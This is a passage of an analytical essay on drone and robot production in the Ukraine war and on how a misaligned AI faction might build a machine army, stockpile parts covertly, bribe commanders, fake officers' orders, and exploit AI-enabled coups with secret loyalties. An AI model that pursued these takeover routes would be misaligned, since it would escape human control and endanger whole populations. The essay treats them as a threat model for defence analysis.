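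In October 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025, and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times. These are deliveries to a single buyer, and they could have risen faster than production if the agency took over purchases that others used to make. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) treats the increase as one in production, and gives it as 370 per cent when a rise to 3.7 times the old level is 270 per cent. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) applies the delivery figure to FPV drones and adds that FPV contracts for 2026 already exceeded the 2025 total by 54 per cent.

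The gap between contracts and deliveries looks widest for ground robots. The ministry had contracted for more than 22,000 by August, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). When the ministry announced that figure in July, Delo.ua reported that units had received "thousands", most of them for carrying supplies. President Zelensky wants Ukraine to produce 50,000 by the end of the year, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), which also puts contracts for the first half of the year at 25,000. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's lower figure for a longer period.

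American targets are far smaller than Ukraine's. In December 2025 the US Defense Department published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) estimates that this is about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. It is closer to a thirtieth of what Ukraine plans to produce in 2026. If each strike sortie took one drone, Ukraine's drone branch alone would use up 300,000 in two months at its October rate. The Pentagon has also bought Ukrainian FPV drones, but the order that UA.News describes was for 1,320.

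### Counting Russia's long-range drones

Russia does not publish how many strike drones it makes, so the figures for its Geran drones come from Ukrainian officials and media. DroneXL (2026) reported an estimate by Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief. LB.ua cites an August estimate by Ukrainian military intelligence, and UNN's *DIU* (2026) gives the agency's October estimate. UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month* gives an estimate by the presidential adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov. The last row comes from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, as cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*.

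| Estimate | Jet-powered, per month | Piston-engined, per month | In stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrskyi, January 2026 | about 12,100 of all types | included | not given |
| Military intelligence, August | 3,000 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| Military intelligence, October | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,200 |
| Beskrestnov, late October | up to 3,700 | not given | not large |
| RBC-Ukraine, 2026 | 2,000 | not given | 10,000 piston-engined |

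Syrskyi's figure was 404 drones a day, about twice the rate military intelligence reported in the autumn. Output may have fallen in between. Vadym Skibitskyi, a deputy head of military intelligence, said Russia made fewer drones in July because it was switching its factories to jet-powered models. Syrskyi may also have counted decoys, which are cheap drones that Russia sends to use up air defence missiles. It is also unclear what the October estimate counts. 24tv.ua's *Россия накопила до 700 баллистических ракет и более 6 тысяч ударных дронов* (2026) gives a total of 10,000 drones a month, but the models it lists add up to about 6,000 Gerans and some hundreds of decoys, which leaves around 3,000 unexplained.

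The estimates agree more closely that Russia keeps few drones in reserve. A stock of 6,200 is about one month's output. Beskrestnov said that dates on the wreckage show Russia firing drones within a week of making them. According to LB.ua, Russia launches 150 to 200 drones a night while it is saving them up, and 600 to 1,000 in a night afterward. The number of drones Russia can launch over the campaign therefore depends on how fast its factories make them.

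### The workers and the parts

To assemble an FPV drone, workers typically bolt four motors to a carbon-fibre frame, solder the motors to a circuit board, fit a camera and a radio, load the software and test the result. If this took one worker two hours, which is only a guess, assembling 15,000 drones a day would take about 3,750 people working eight-hour shifts, far fewer than the 114,000 people Ukraine counted in Russia's drone force in May. Making the parts takes many more workers, most of them in other countries.

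China produces 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of a RUSI article by Andreas Urbanski. China also makes most of the world's lithium batteries. Since 2025 it has tightened export controls on rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets. LB.ua reports that most components of Russia's jet-powered Geran drones are Chinese. Experts cited in Mind.ua's *Military expert points to Achilles' heel in Russian drone production* put the foreign share of parts in Russian drones at more than 70 per cent, though that estimate appears to date from early 2024.

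Even Russia's efforts to make more of its own materials rely on Chinese supplies. Russia plans to add 500 tonnes of annual carbon-fibre production by 2029 at Alabuga, the industrial zone in Tatarstan where it builds Gerans. The Institute for the Study of War calculates that this would be enough for another 28,000 drones a year, according to UNIAN. But in early 2026 China supplied 46 tonnes of the chemical precursor that Russia uses to make the fibre.

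As long as people must build the machines, some of the bargaining power that soldiers lose would pass to workers and to the governments that can close their factories. A country with magnet factories and almost no army might have more to offer a faction than a country with half a million infantry. Its help would also be more valuable because it could supply the rival instead.

Workers would find it harder than soldiers to refuse to help an AI faction. A soldier usually knows which side the army is on, but someone who winds motors in Shenzhen may not know who will use them. An AI faction could order through an ordinary company and pay the normal price. Assemblers are also easier to replace than trained pilots. They work for many employers, so no single union or company could withhold the whole supply. Dnes.bg reports that about 280 Ukrainian firms now make ground robots.

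A government could refuse more easily, and its refusal might take effect quickly. If Russia's Geran factories stopped, the reserve of these drones would last about a month at the present rate of use. But a faction that expected this would first stockpile parts, including magnets, which are small and keep for years.

### Robots that build robots

To escape this dependence, a faction would need machines that could do the whole of the work:

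- Robots would have to handle flexible cables, solder small joints and work out why a finished drone won't fly.
- They would have to repair the factory's equipment and each other.
- The suppliers would have to automate too, including the mines, the magnet and battery plants, and the chip factories.
- The faction would need enough electricity for all of this, and machines to build and mend the power lines.

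Partial automation can greatly raise output and still leave people in control of it. Suppose building a robot and its parts takes 100 hours of human work, and machines take over 95 of them. The same workforce can then build 20 times as many robots, but production stops if the people who do the other five hours walk out. The number of robots can grow without more human labour only when machines do those five hours too.

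In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought, an organisation in Oxford, argue that this could happen quickly once AI can do all mental work. They expect AI systems to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. For example, a person with little training could follow an AI system's instructions through each step of a repair. Robots would then replace the workers. Forethought estimates that even with today's physical technology, robots and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. The last stage, in which microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks, is far more speculative.

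A doubling time of one year would be very fast, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. A group of machines could conceivably manage it, though. If building one robot, along with its share of the factories and mines, takes 8,000 hours of robot labour, a robot that works around the clock can do it in about 11 months. But 8,000 hours may be far too few when the count includes the chip plant and the power station.

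If Forethought is right about the order of events, workers would become more valuable before they became unnecessary. While AI systems directed people, each extra worker would add more output than one does today, so a faction might pay workers well. It would also spend part of that output on robots to replace them.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI-run industry makes about a million robots a month in 2028, partly by converting existing factories. According to Urbanski's article, the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, all American makers together sold fewer than 500, and Chinese firms had close to 90 per cent of the market. World sales that year were therefore probably above 11,000. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is about a thousand times as many, or ten doublings.

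Besides humanoids, factories can use industrial robots, which are mostly mechanical arms that repeat a few movements in a place designed around them. China installed 295,000 of these in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. China's annual installations would have to double a little over five times to reach 12 million, and a faction would still need something to do the jobs that fixed arms can't.

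The most obvious objection to these forecasts is that robots lack dexterity. Vision of Humanity reports that Stanford University's AI Index found that AI-powered robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. That figure probably overstates the difficulty for a drone factory. Everyday tasks vary from one home to the next, while a factory can present the same part at the same angle thousands of times, and engineers can redesign a drone to have fewer cables to connect. Repair work is much more like the everyday tasks, because machines break in different ways, so it might be one of the last jobs that people keep.

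Supply chains are probably a more serious obstacle than dexterity, since one missing part can stop a whole factory. A faction could build motors without rare-earth magnets, but they would be heavier for the same power, which matters a great deal for flying drones. Chips are even harder to make, because chip plants take years to build and depend on specialised equipment from a few companies. A faction could stockpile chips or capture a plant, but until it could build new plants itself, its growth would depend on existing plants.

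The robots would need little electricity to run. A million of them drawing 500 watts each all day would use 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Smelting metal, refining rare earths and making chips would take far more, and the faction's data centres would draw on the same supply. New power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build, so energy might limit the later doublings more than the early ones.

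### How long parity would take

If a machine force starts with 1 per cent of a human army's strength and the army stays the same size, the force has to grow a hundredfold to match it, which takes about 6.6 doublings. The table shows how long this would take from different starting points.

| Starting strength, as a share of the army's | Doublings to parity | At six months each | At twelve months each |
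|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

A machine force that grows by doubling gains most of its strength near the end. If it started at 1 per cent of the army's strength, it would reach only 10 per cent halfway through the time to parity, and 50 per cent one doubling before parity. A government that waited until the machines looked dangerous would have little time left to negotiate.

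Wartime production has grown at about these speeds. Savage's *Ukraine conflict*, written for Janes, reports a claim by Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, that the country made nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day in July 2024. If it could make 15,000 a day in June 2026, output doubled about every 11 and a half months. Bloomberg reported that Russian drone production in April 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of just under 11 months. Ukraine's FPV deliveries rose to 3.7 times the previous year's level, which implies a doubling time of a little over six months.

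None of these countries has kept up that pace for 6.6 doublings. vg.hu's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) reports that Russian FPV production grew about thirtyfold in three years, which is 4.9 doublings, and the early doublings came much faster than the later ones. Both countries also started from almost nothing and could buy parts from a large civilian electronics industry. A faction that wanted a hundred times as many drones as Russia makes now would need hundreds of millions of sets of motors a year, and would also have to expand the parts industry.

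The army would still have value at parity. By the formula for swing value, with m at 2, an army as strong as each of two equal factions would shift the odds by 60 points. The shift would fall to about 10 points once each faction was ten times as strong as the army, which would take another 3.3 doublings in the factions' strength.

### Machines that wear out

Doubling a factory's output doubles the size of an army only if the machines last as long as before. In a steady state, the number of machines in service equals the number produced per day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. If each robot lasts a day, keeping 1,000 at the front takes 1,000 new robots a day, or 365,000 a year, which is more than seven times Ukraine's 2026 target of 50,000. Producing 50,000 a year would keep about 137 robots at the front if each lasted a day.

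Ukraine does better than this, because the estimate that most ground robots last about a day includes machines that just ran out of battery. If crews could recover and recharge them so that each lasted ten days, 36,500 a year would keep 1,000 in service. Repairs that make robots last twice as long add as much to the force as doubling production. A rival that learned to destroy robots twice as fast would cancel out that doubling of production.

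A faction at war would also have to divide its output between machines that fight and machines that build. Suppose its industry could double every 12 months if it put everything it made into new factories. If it sent half of its output to the front, doubling would take 24 months, and the 6.6 doublings to parity would take more than 13 years. A faction would therefore build up much faster in peacetime, which gives its rival a reason to attack early.

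### Shortcuts

A faction could shorten the wait by capturing existing machines. Suppose it has a strength of 1 against a human army's 100, and seizes drones worth a tenth of the army's strength. The balance is then 11 against 90, and parity is three doublings away instead of 6.6. If each doubling takes six months, the capture would save almost two years. But Russia's reserve of Gerans would last only about a month, and somebody has to unpack, arm and launch FPV drones. Capturing the factories might be worth more, if the workers stayed.

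It could also build the cheapest machines first. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, while a ground robot can cost tens of thousands, according to Dnes.bg. More complicated designs also take more time. Russia needed about two and a half years to go from experimental jet-powered drones to 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. A faction with thousands of FPV drones could make an area too dangerous to cross long before its machines could search a town, so it would probably stop needing human gunners before it stopped needing human infantry.

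The faction might start building its army before anyone knew it existed. Companies already order motors and batteries by the million, so a faction that controlled a few businesses could stockpile them without declaring war. Governments would then be negotiating with a force that had already doubled in size several times.

### Bombing the factories

Rivals would try to delay a machine army by attacking production. Ukraine's strikes have led Russia to move part of its Geran production underground. According to UNIAN, the Institute for the Study of War estimates that the underground space at Alabuga covers 42,000 square metres, within a building site of about 500 hectares that Russia began to develop in late April 2026. LB.ua reports that construction continues around the clock, with extra workers from other countries. The construction uses money that could have bought drones, but analysts at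 Dnipro OSINT, a Ukrainian group that studies satellite images, say the plants are becoming harder and more expensive to destroy.

So far the strikes have not visibly cut output. Ukrainian intelligence estimated output at 5,800 Gerans a month in August and 6,000 in October. Russia is also planning for more. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports that Zelensky cited internal Russian documents on the country's 2027 weapons budget. Ukraine has attacked assembly plants and suppliers, including the Energia plant in Yelets. UNN says losing that plant would complicate missile and drone production.

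Suppliers may be a better target than the drone makers themselves. Small drone workshops can move into any basement, and Ukraine's 160 FPV makers would be hard to find and destroy one by one. Trench Art describes many of Ukraine's early workshops as small operations that ran on private donations. A magnet refinery, a chip plant or the power station that supplies it can't be hidden in a basement.

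Even moderate damage adds up over several years. A force that would otherwise double every six months grows by only 60 per cent if its rival destroys a fifth of it and its factories in each period. It then takes 4.9 years to reach parity rather than 3.3. If the rival destroys half each time, the force never grows. Two factions that could do this to each other might both keep depending on human armies for as long as the bombing lasted, unless it also destroyed those armies' supplies.

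## What soldiers can offer besides firepower

Bombing might keep machine armies small for years, but soldiers may have something to offer even a faction that no longer needs them to fight. Besides the power to fight, which is the strength an army adds to one side, it has a power to refuse, which is the harm it can do to whoever depends on it by staying in barracks, letting a crowd through or keeping a gate shut. A palace guard of 200 would be useless against a foreign army, but if it stopped obeying the king, he could lose the palace the same day.

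### Why rulers needed willing soldiers

A common account of European history holds that ordinary people won political rights because rulers needed them as soldiers. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender begin this account with the musket, which took little training and worked best in volleys, so large armies won. Rulers needed officials to collect taxes and to recruit and supply these armies. Rulers granted representation in return for taxes and conscription, and later extended the vote under threat of revolution.

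Railways then made mass armies much easier to move and feed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways greatly increased the size of armies in the nineteenth century, but found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised. They also found that weapons able to strike precisely from a distance later made mass armies less desirable, which suggests that technology could make large numbers of soldiers unnecessary.

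Soldiers who don't mutiny can still resist by fighting badly. In the theory of *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), a mass army is effective only if its conscripts make an effort, so a ruling elite that needs such an army may choose to share power to give the conscripts a reason to fight.

*Commentary on: Military Institutions and Citizenship in Western Societies* (2025) summarises a 1976 article by the American sociologist Morris Janowitz, who studied the rise and decline of the mass army. Military service was integral to citizenship in the nineteenth century, but in the 1960s forces that relied on conscription began to give way to smaller volunteer ones. Janowitz worried that a volunteer army would drift away from the society it served. He also recognised that citizen armies and parliaments had developed together only in the West, since Russia and Japan industrialised without the same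 result.

Western Europeans kept the vote despite the decline. Historian James Sheehan's *The Future of Conscription* (2011) describes the end of conscription there as the last step in a long and largely silent revolution, after which states remained civilian and democratic. But those governments still needed taxpayers and workers, and an AI faction might eventually need neither.

### Testing the link with data

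Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription came before wider voting rights. In 1,371 yearly observations of countries where some men could not vote, they found 47 extensions of the male vote to new social classes. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. At those rates, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of an extension during a four-year war, compared with 6 per cent for a country without it.

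The researchers found no similar effect on voting rights for women, whom almost no state conscripted. That makes it more likely that conscription itself mattered, rather than a general wave of reform. But the study covers only 47 extensions, so a few unusual countries could change the estimate considerably.

Rulers might have granted reform to reward soldiers or because they feared them. If fear were the main reason, reform should have been most likely just after a war, when armed men came home, and should have gone beyond the vote. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy in general, even after wars, so they favour the view that rulers granted reform in exchange for military service. Aidt and Jensen (2014) give more weight to fear. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution drove voting reform in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and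 some evidence that war did too.

Soldiers mostly got concessions while rulers still needed or feared them, so an army helping an AI faction would do better to negotiate its reward before the faction wins.

### Armies that cannot refuse

In 2014 Noah Smith, who later declared armies without drones obsolete, argued that robot armies would end this kind of bargaining. In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he wrote that guns gave ordinary people power because they could learn to use them in their spare time, and that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over. Once autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale, he argued, their owners could permanently ignore public opinion. He compared this to an oil state, whose government gets its money from oil instead of from its people's work.

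Tanks and aircraft had already moved some way in this direction. Hariri and Wingender report that, at a given level of income, autocracies with more advanced arms than the median autocracy are half as likely to become democratic as those with less advanced arms. Resistance to a regime made democracy more likely only where weapons were no more advanced than the economy. Their larger study, *Jumping the Gun* (2023), covers 29 military technologies in all independent countries from 1820 to 2010 and concludes that the spread of these weapons held democracy back. Wingender told Scientia that modern autocrats need "fewer loyal men". They still need some, because a helicopter crew can refuse to take off.

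Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) claims that advanced AI could remove even these people. Today a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits what the dictator can do. Robots that fully replaced soldiers might obey one person without any such reluctance. The report describes four ways to use such machines in a coup:

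- A head of state or general gives orders to military AI that puts that person's commands above the law.
- A developer builds in a secret loyalty that the army's tests miss.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes over the army's machines.
- A small group secretly builds a robot force of its own.

All four require AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote, and the first three also require armies to have put AI in charge of their weapons.

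The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers facing a coup mainly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, which starts to look true if nobody contradicts them. Davidson thinks a tenth of a military's AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

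Human soldiers have not been a reliable check on coups, however. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from them. Conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup in Chile, and Argentina had several coups while it had conscription. French conscripts did refuse to join officers who tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle, but the researchers consider that an exception. Ordinary soldiers find it hard to coordinate a refusal, so their officers' attitudes probably matter more. Forethought's warning still applies, because machines that replaced soldiers could replace the officers too.

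Machines could also weaken the restraint that public grief places on war. In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army major Bradley Craycraft argues that voters will have less reason to oppose wars in which none of their soldiers die. An AI faction has no voters, so it would not face this opposition.

### Refusing a faction that has no subjects

Forethought is mainly concerned with human leaders who stop needing other people. A misaligned AI faction might never have commanded people at all. People's refusal to cooperate can hurt such a faction only where it still needs human labor. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that an AI system that harms the people who maintain it endangers its own survival.

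Researchers disagree about how long AI systems will need people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, says that AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without people within ten years. Lee, who debates her there, considers that unlikely. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls it plausible that within five to ten years AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without humans.

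A faction would become hard to blackmail well before that. Cotra also suggests asking how many people a given number of AI systems would need, and whether those people would have to be experts. If software could guide any willing person through a repair, a faction could easily replace an experienced engineer who refused. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots take over the work. A mass refusal during that stage could do great damage, but most of those refusing would be electricians and mechanics rather than infantry.

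Soldiers could still make such a strike more effective. Workers at a power station may give in if a faction threatens them with drones, but they have a better chance of holding out if an army can shoot the drones down. A faction could instead hire the army to force the workers back inside.

To refuse an AI faction, people also have to know that their orders come from it, and a faction could give its orders through a human leader. Forethought considers a coup in which the plotters use AI systems without realising that the systems are misaligned. The plotters might rule only until the systems took power for themselves, and the soldiers who obeyed the plotters would have helped an AI faction without asking it for anything.

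### Services an army could sell

Armed forces control airfields, depots, radar stations and large stocks of weapons. Buying these might work better for a faction than capturing them, because defenders under attack can blow up a depot, while willing sellers can include spare parts and crews. But an army can hand over a depot only once, so it would do better to deliver the contents in instalments. In the extreme case, a faction might pay the people who control nuclear weapons not to fire them at its data centres.

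Guards and repair crews could sell their services for longer. Military engineers practise restoring power and clearing mines under fire, which few civilian contractors do. Guards can also still refuse to cooperate after losing most of their ability to fight. A rifleman who couldn't stop a drone attack could still let a saboteur into the building. This would make guards worth paying well but dangerous to hire, so a faction might put robots inside its data centres early on and keep people at the outer fence.

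A faction would pay for policing only where it needed the population. If its chip factory depended on a nearby city, someone would have to keep the roads open and stop looting, and residents might obey local police more readily than armed robots. Force alone may not keep a population under control. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. Soldiers who policed a city for a faction would be paid for making residents obey, and the residents might get nothing in return.

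Governments could lend a faction legal authority by licensing its power stations, approving its imports, or sending troops to escort its supplies. This would be most useful while the faction still bought parts through ordinary companies and kept money in banks, because a court could freeze its accounts. The authority would be much less useful if people learned whom the government was serving and stopped obeying it.

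The safest thing for soldiers to offer would be to stay out of the fight. In the lopsided war described earlier, the army's absence was worth up to 16.5 points to the stronger faction. The faction could check from satellite pictures that tanks had not left their bases, though hidden drone crews would be harder to watch. This offer still depends on the army's power to fight, since a faction would have no reason to reward it for staying out if it could do no harm by joining.

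### Who would do the selling

A government, a commander and a single soldier could each make a deal, but they would have very different things to offer.

| Seller | What the seller could deliver | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Legal authority, a treaty, the whole army's help or neutrality | Negotiates slowly, and some units may disobey |
| Commander | A base, a depot or a brigade | Needs subordinates to cooperate |
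| Individual soldier | A password, a key or an open gate | Has little protection if the buyer doesn't pay |

A government might demand territory and a lasting guarantee for its citizens, while a commander might settle for money and a safe place for a few relatives. A faction that could get what it needed from commanders would have little reason to discuss guarantees for everyone else.

Suppose ten commanders each control a depot, and the faction needs the contents of any three. The commanders could negotiate together and ask for most of what three depots are worth to the faction. But if they negotiate separately, each knows that seven of them will get nothing, so each has a reason to accept a low offer before someone else does. The Taliban took parts of Afghanistan in 2021 in much this way, making deals with local commanders who then surrendered without a fight.

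The faction would also want the other seven to stay passive. Singh's account of coups suggests that it could use the units it had bought to seize a few visible places, then announce that the army had changed sides. An AI system could also send convincing fake messages from senior officers, and a garrison with no other reliable source of news might believe them.

Davidson's account also suggests a defence. He agrees that a third of an army cannot beat the other two thirds if those two thirds all know they are on the same side. So a government that wanted to bargain for its people would need its soldiers to be confident, before any offer arrived, that the others would refuse too. It would need ways of communicating that a faction couldn't fake, and it could require two people to open each depot. Secret offers are also risky for the faction, because an officer who turns one down can report it.

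### Whether cheap drones arm the people

The best reply to Smith's pessimism is that a drone can be a people's weapon as much as a rifle can. Hariri and Wingender quote George Orwell's rule that "when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, the common people have a chance." FPV drones fit that description, and an individual can assemble one. Craycraft notes that commercial electronics and software have given middle powers and non-state groups access to precise weapons.

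A human army with drones could therefore be a better ally than the infantry it replaced. Ukraine's drone branch hits far more targets per person than the rest of the armed forces. Suppose drones doubled the strength of the army in the earlier example from 40 to 80. With m at 2 and two factions of 100, its swing value would rise from 32 points to 53. If the factions then grew to 1,000 each, the swing value would fall to about 8. People's bargaining power could increase for several years before it collapsed, and a government might mistake the increase for a lasting one.

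Ukraine's volunteer workshops are a useful test of Orwell's rule. Donations paid for many of the early ones, so people made effective weapons without waiting for a ministry to order them. But they were supplying their own country's army, not resisting a ruler who wanted to shut them down. Soldiers held the front, and the state later bought drones in large numbers. The workshops show that ordinary people can strengthen a friendly army quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that people could arm themselves against a faction that controlled the skies.

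A drone war is also expensive, even though a single drone is cheap. Russia claims it can supply 15,000 FPV drones a day, which would cost $6 million a day at $400 each. Volunteers can pay for some of a country's drones, but not that many, and their workshops still depend on imported motors and magnets.

Whoever controls the software and communications can weaken a human drone force without attacking it, as Russia found when its units lost Starlink. A faction that took over a satellite network, or gained access to the company that wrote the drones' software, might do the same to an entire army. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, which would limit the damage any one of them could do.

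Simple drones might be safer for people in this situation. A person can fly a fibre-optic FPV drone by hand, with no radio link for a faction to jam and little software for it to corrupt. Even a faction with software pilots might keep a few of these human pilots in reserve, in case a decoy or hack defeated every copy of the software at once.

Smith himself expects armies to need human drone operators for only a short time. In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), he writes that the need for skilled operators limits how many drones an army can use at once, and that AI is about to change this. He expects war to depend more on capital and knowledge and less on labour. If he is right, Orwell's condition would fail even if each drone stayed cheap, because the winning weapon would be the whole system of factories, chips and software.

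### What human allies cost

A faction would have to weigh an army's help against the risk that its human allies would leak its plans. Thousands of soldiers cannot prepare an attack without their families and suppliers noticing and without leaving traces on phone networks, and a rival AI system could search all that evidence quickly. The faction could tell each unit very little, but units that know little coordinate badly and have more reason to suspect a trick.

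People can also defect. An army that changed sides once for a better offer could do so again, and would take its knowledge of the faction's defences with it. A rival could turn the faction's machines against it too, by hacking them or by having built in the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought describes. But the faction can only guess what a general is planning, while it can inspect a machine's code and replace it.

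Soldiers need sleep, food, medical care and time away from the front, and exhausted units may leave, as tens of thousands of Cortés's allies did in the middle of the siege. Drone crews avoid some of the dangers of infantry work, but they still face strain and risk. Michael Kofman, a military analyst whom Smith quotes, reported that Ukrainian casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops.

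Soldiers would want safety for their families as well as wages, so they might refuse to serve a faction that released a pathogen or bombed their cities' power supply. To keep them, the faction would have to give up weapons that its rival could still use. This restraint might be the most valuable part of the deal for people, but it would also give the faction a reason to stop relying on human soldiers as soon as it could.

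Factions could therefore reject an army that still had some military value. The original army of 40 had a swing value of only about 4 points between factions of 1,000. If supplying, protecting and watching the soldiers took resources worth 5 points, a faction would turn them away. It might still pay them a little to stay at home, but only if it believed its rival would take them.
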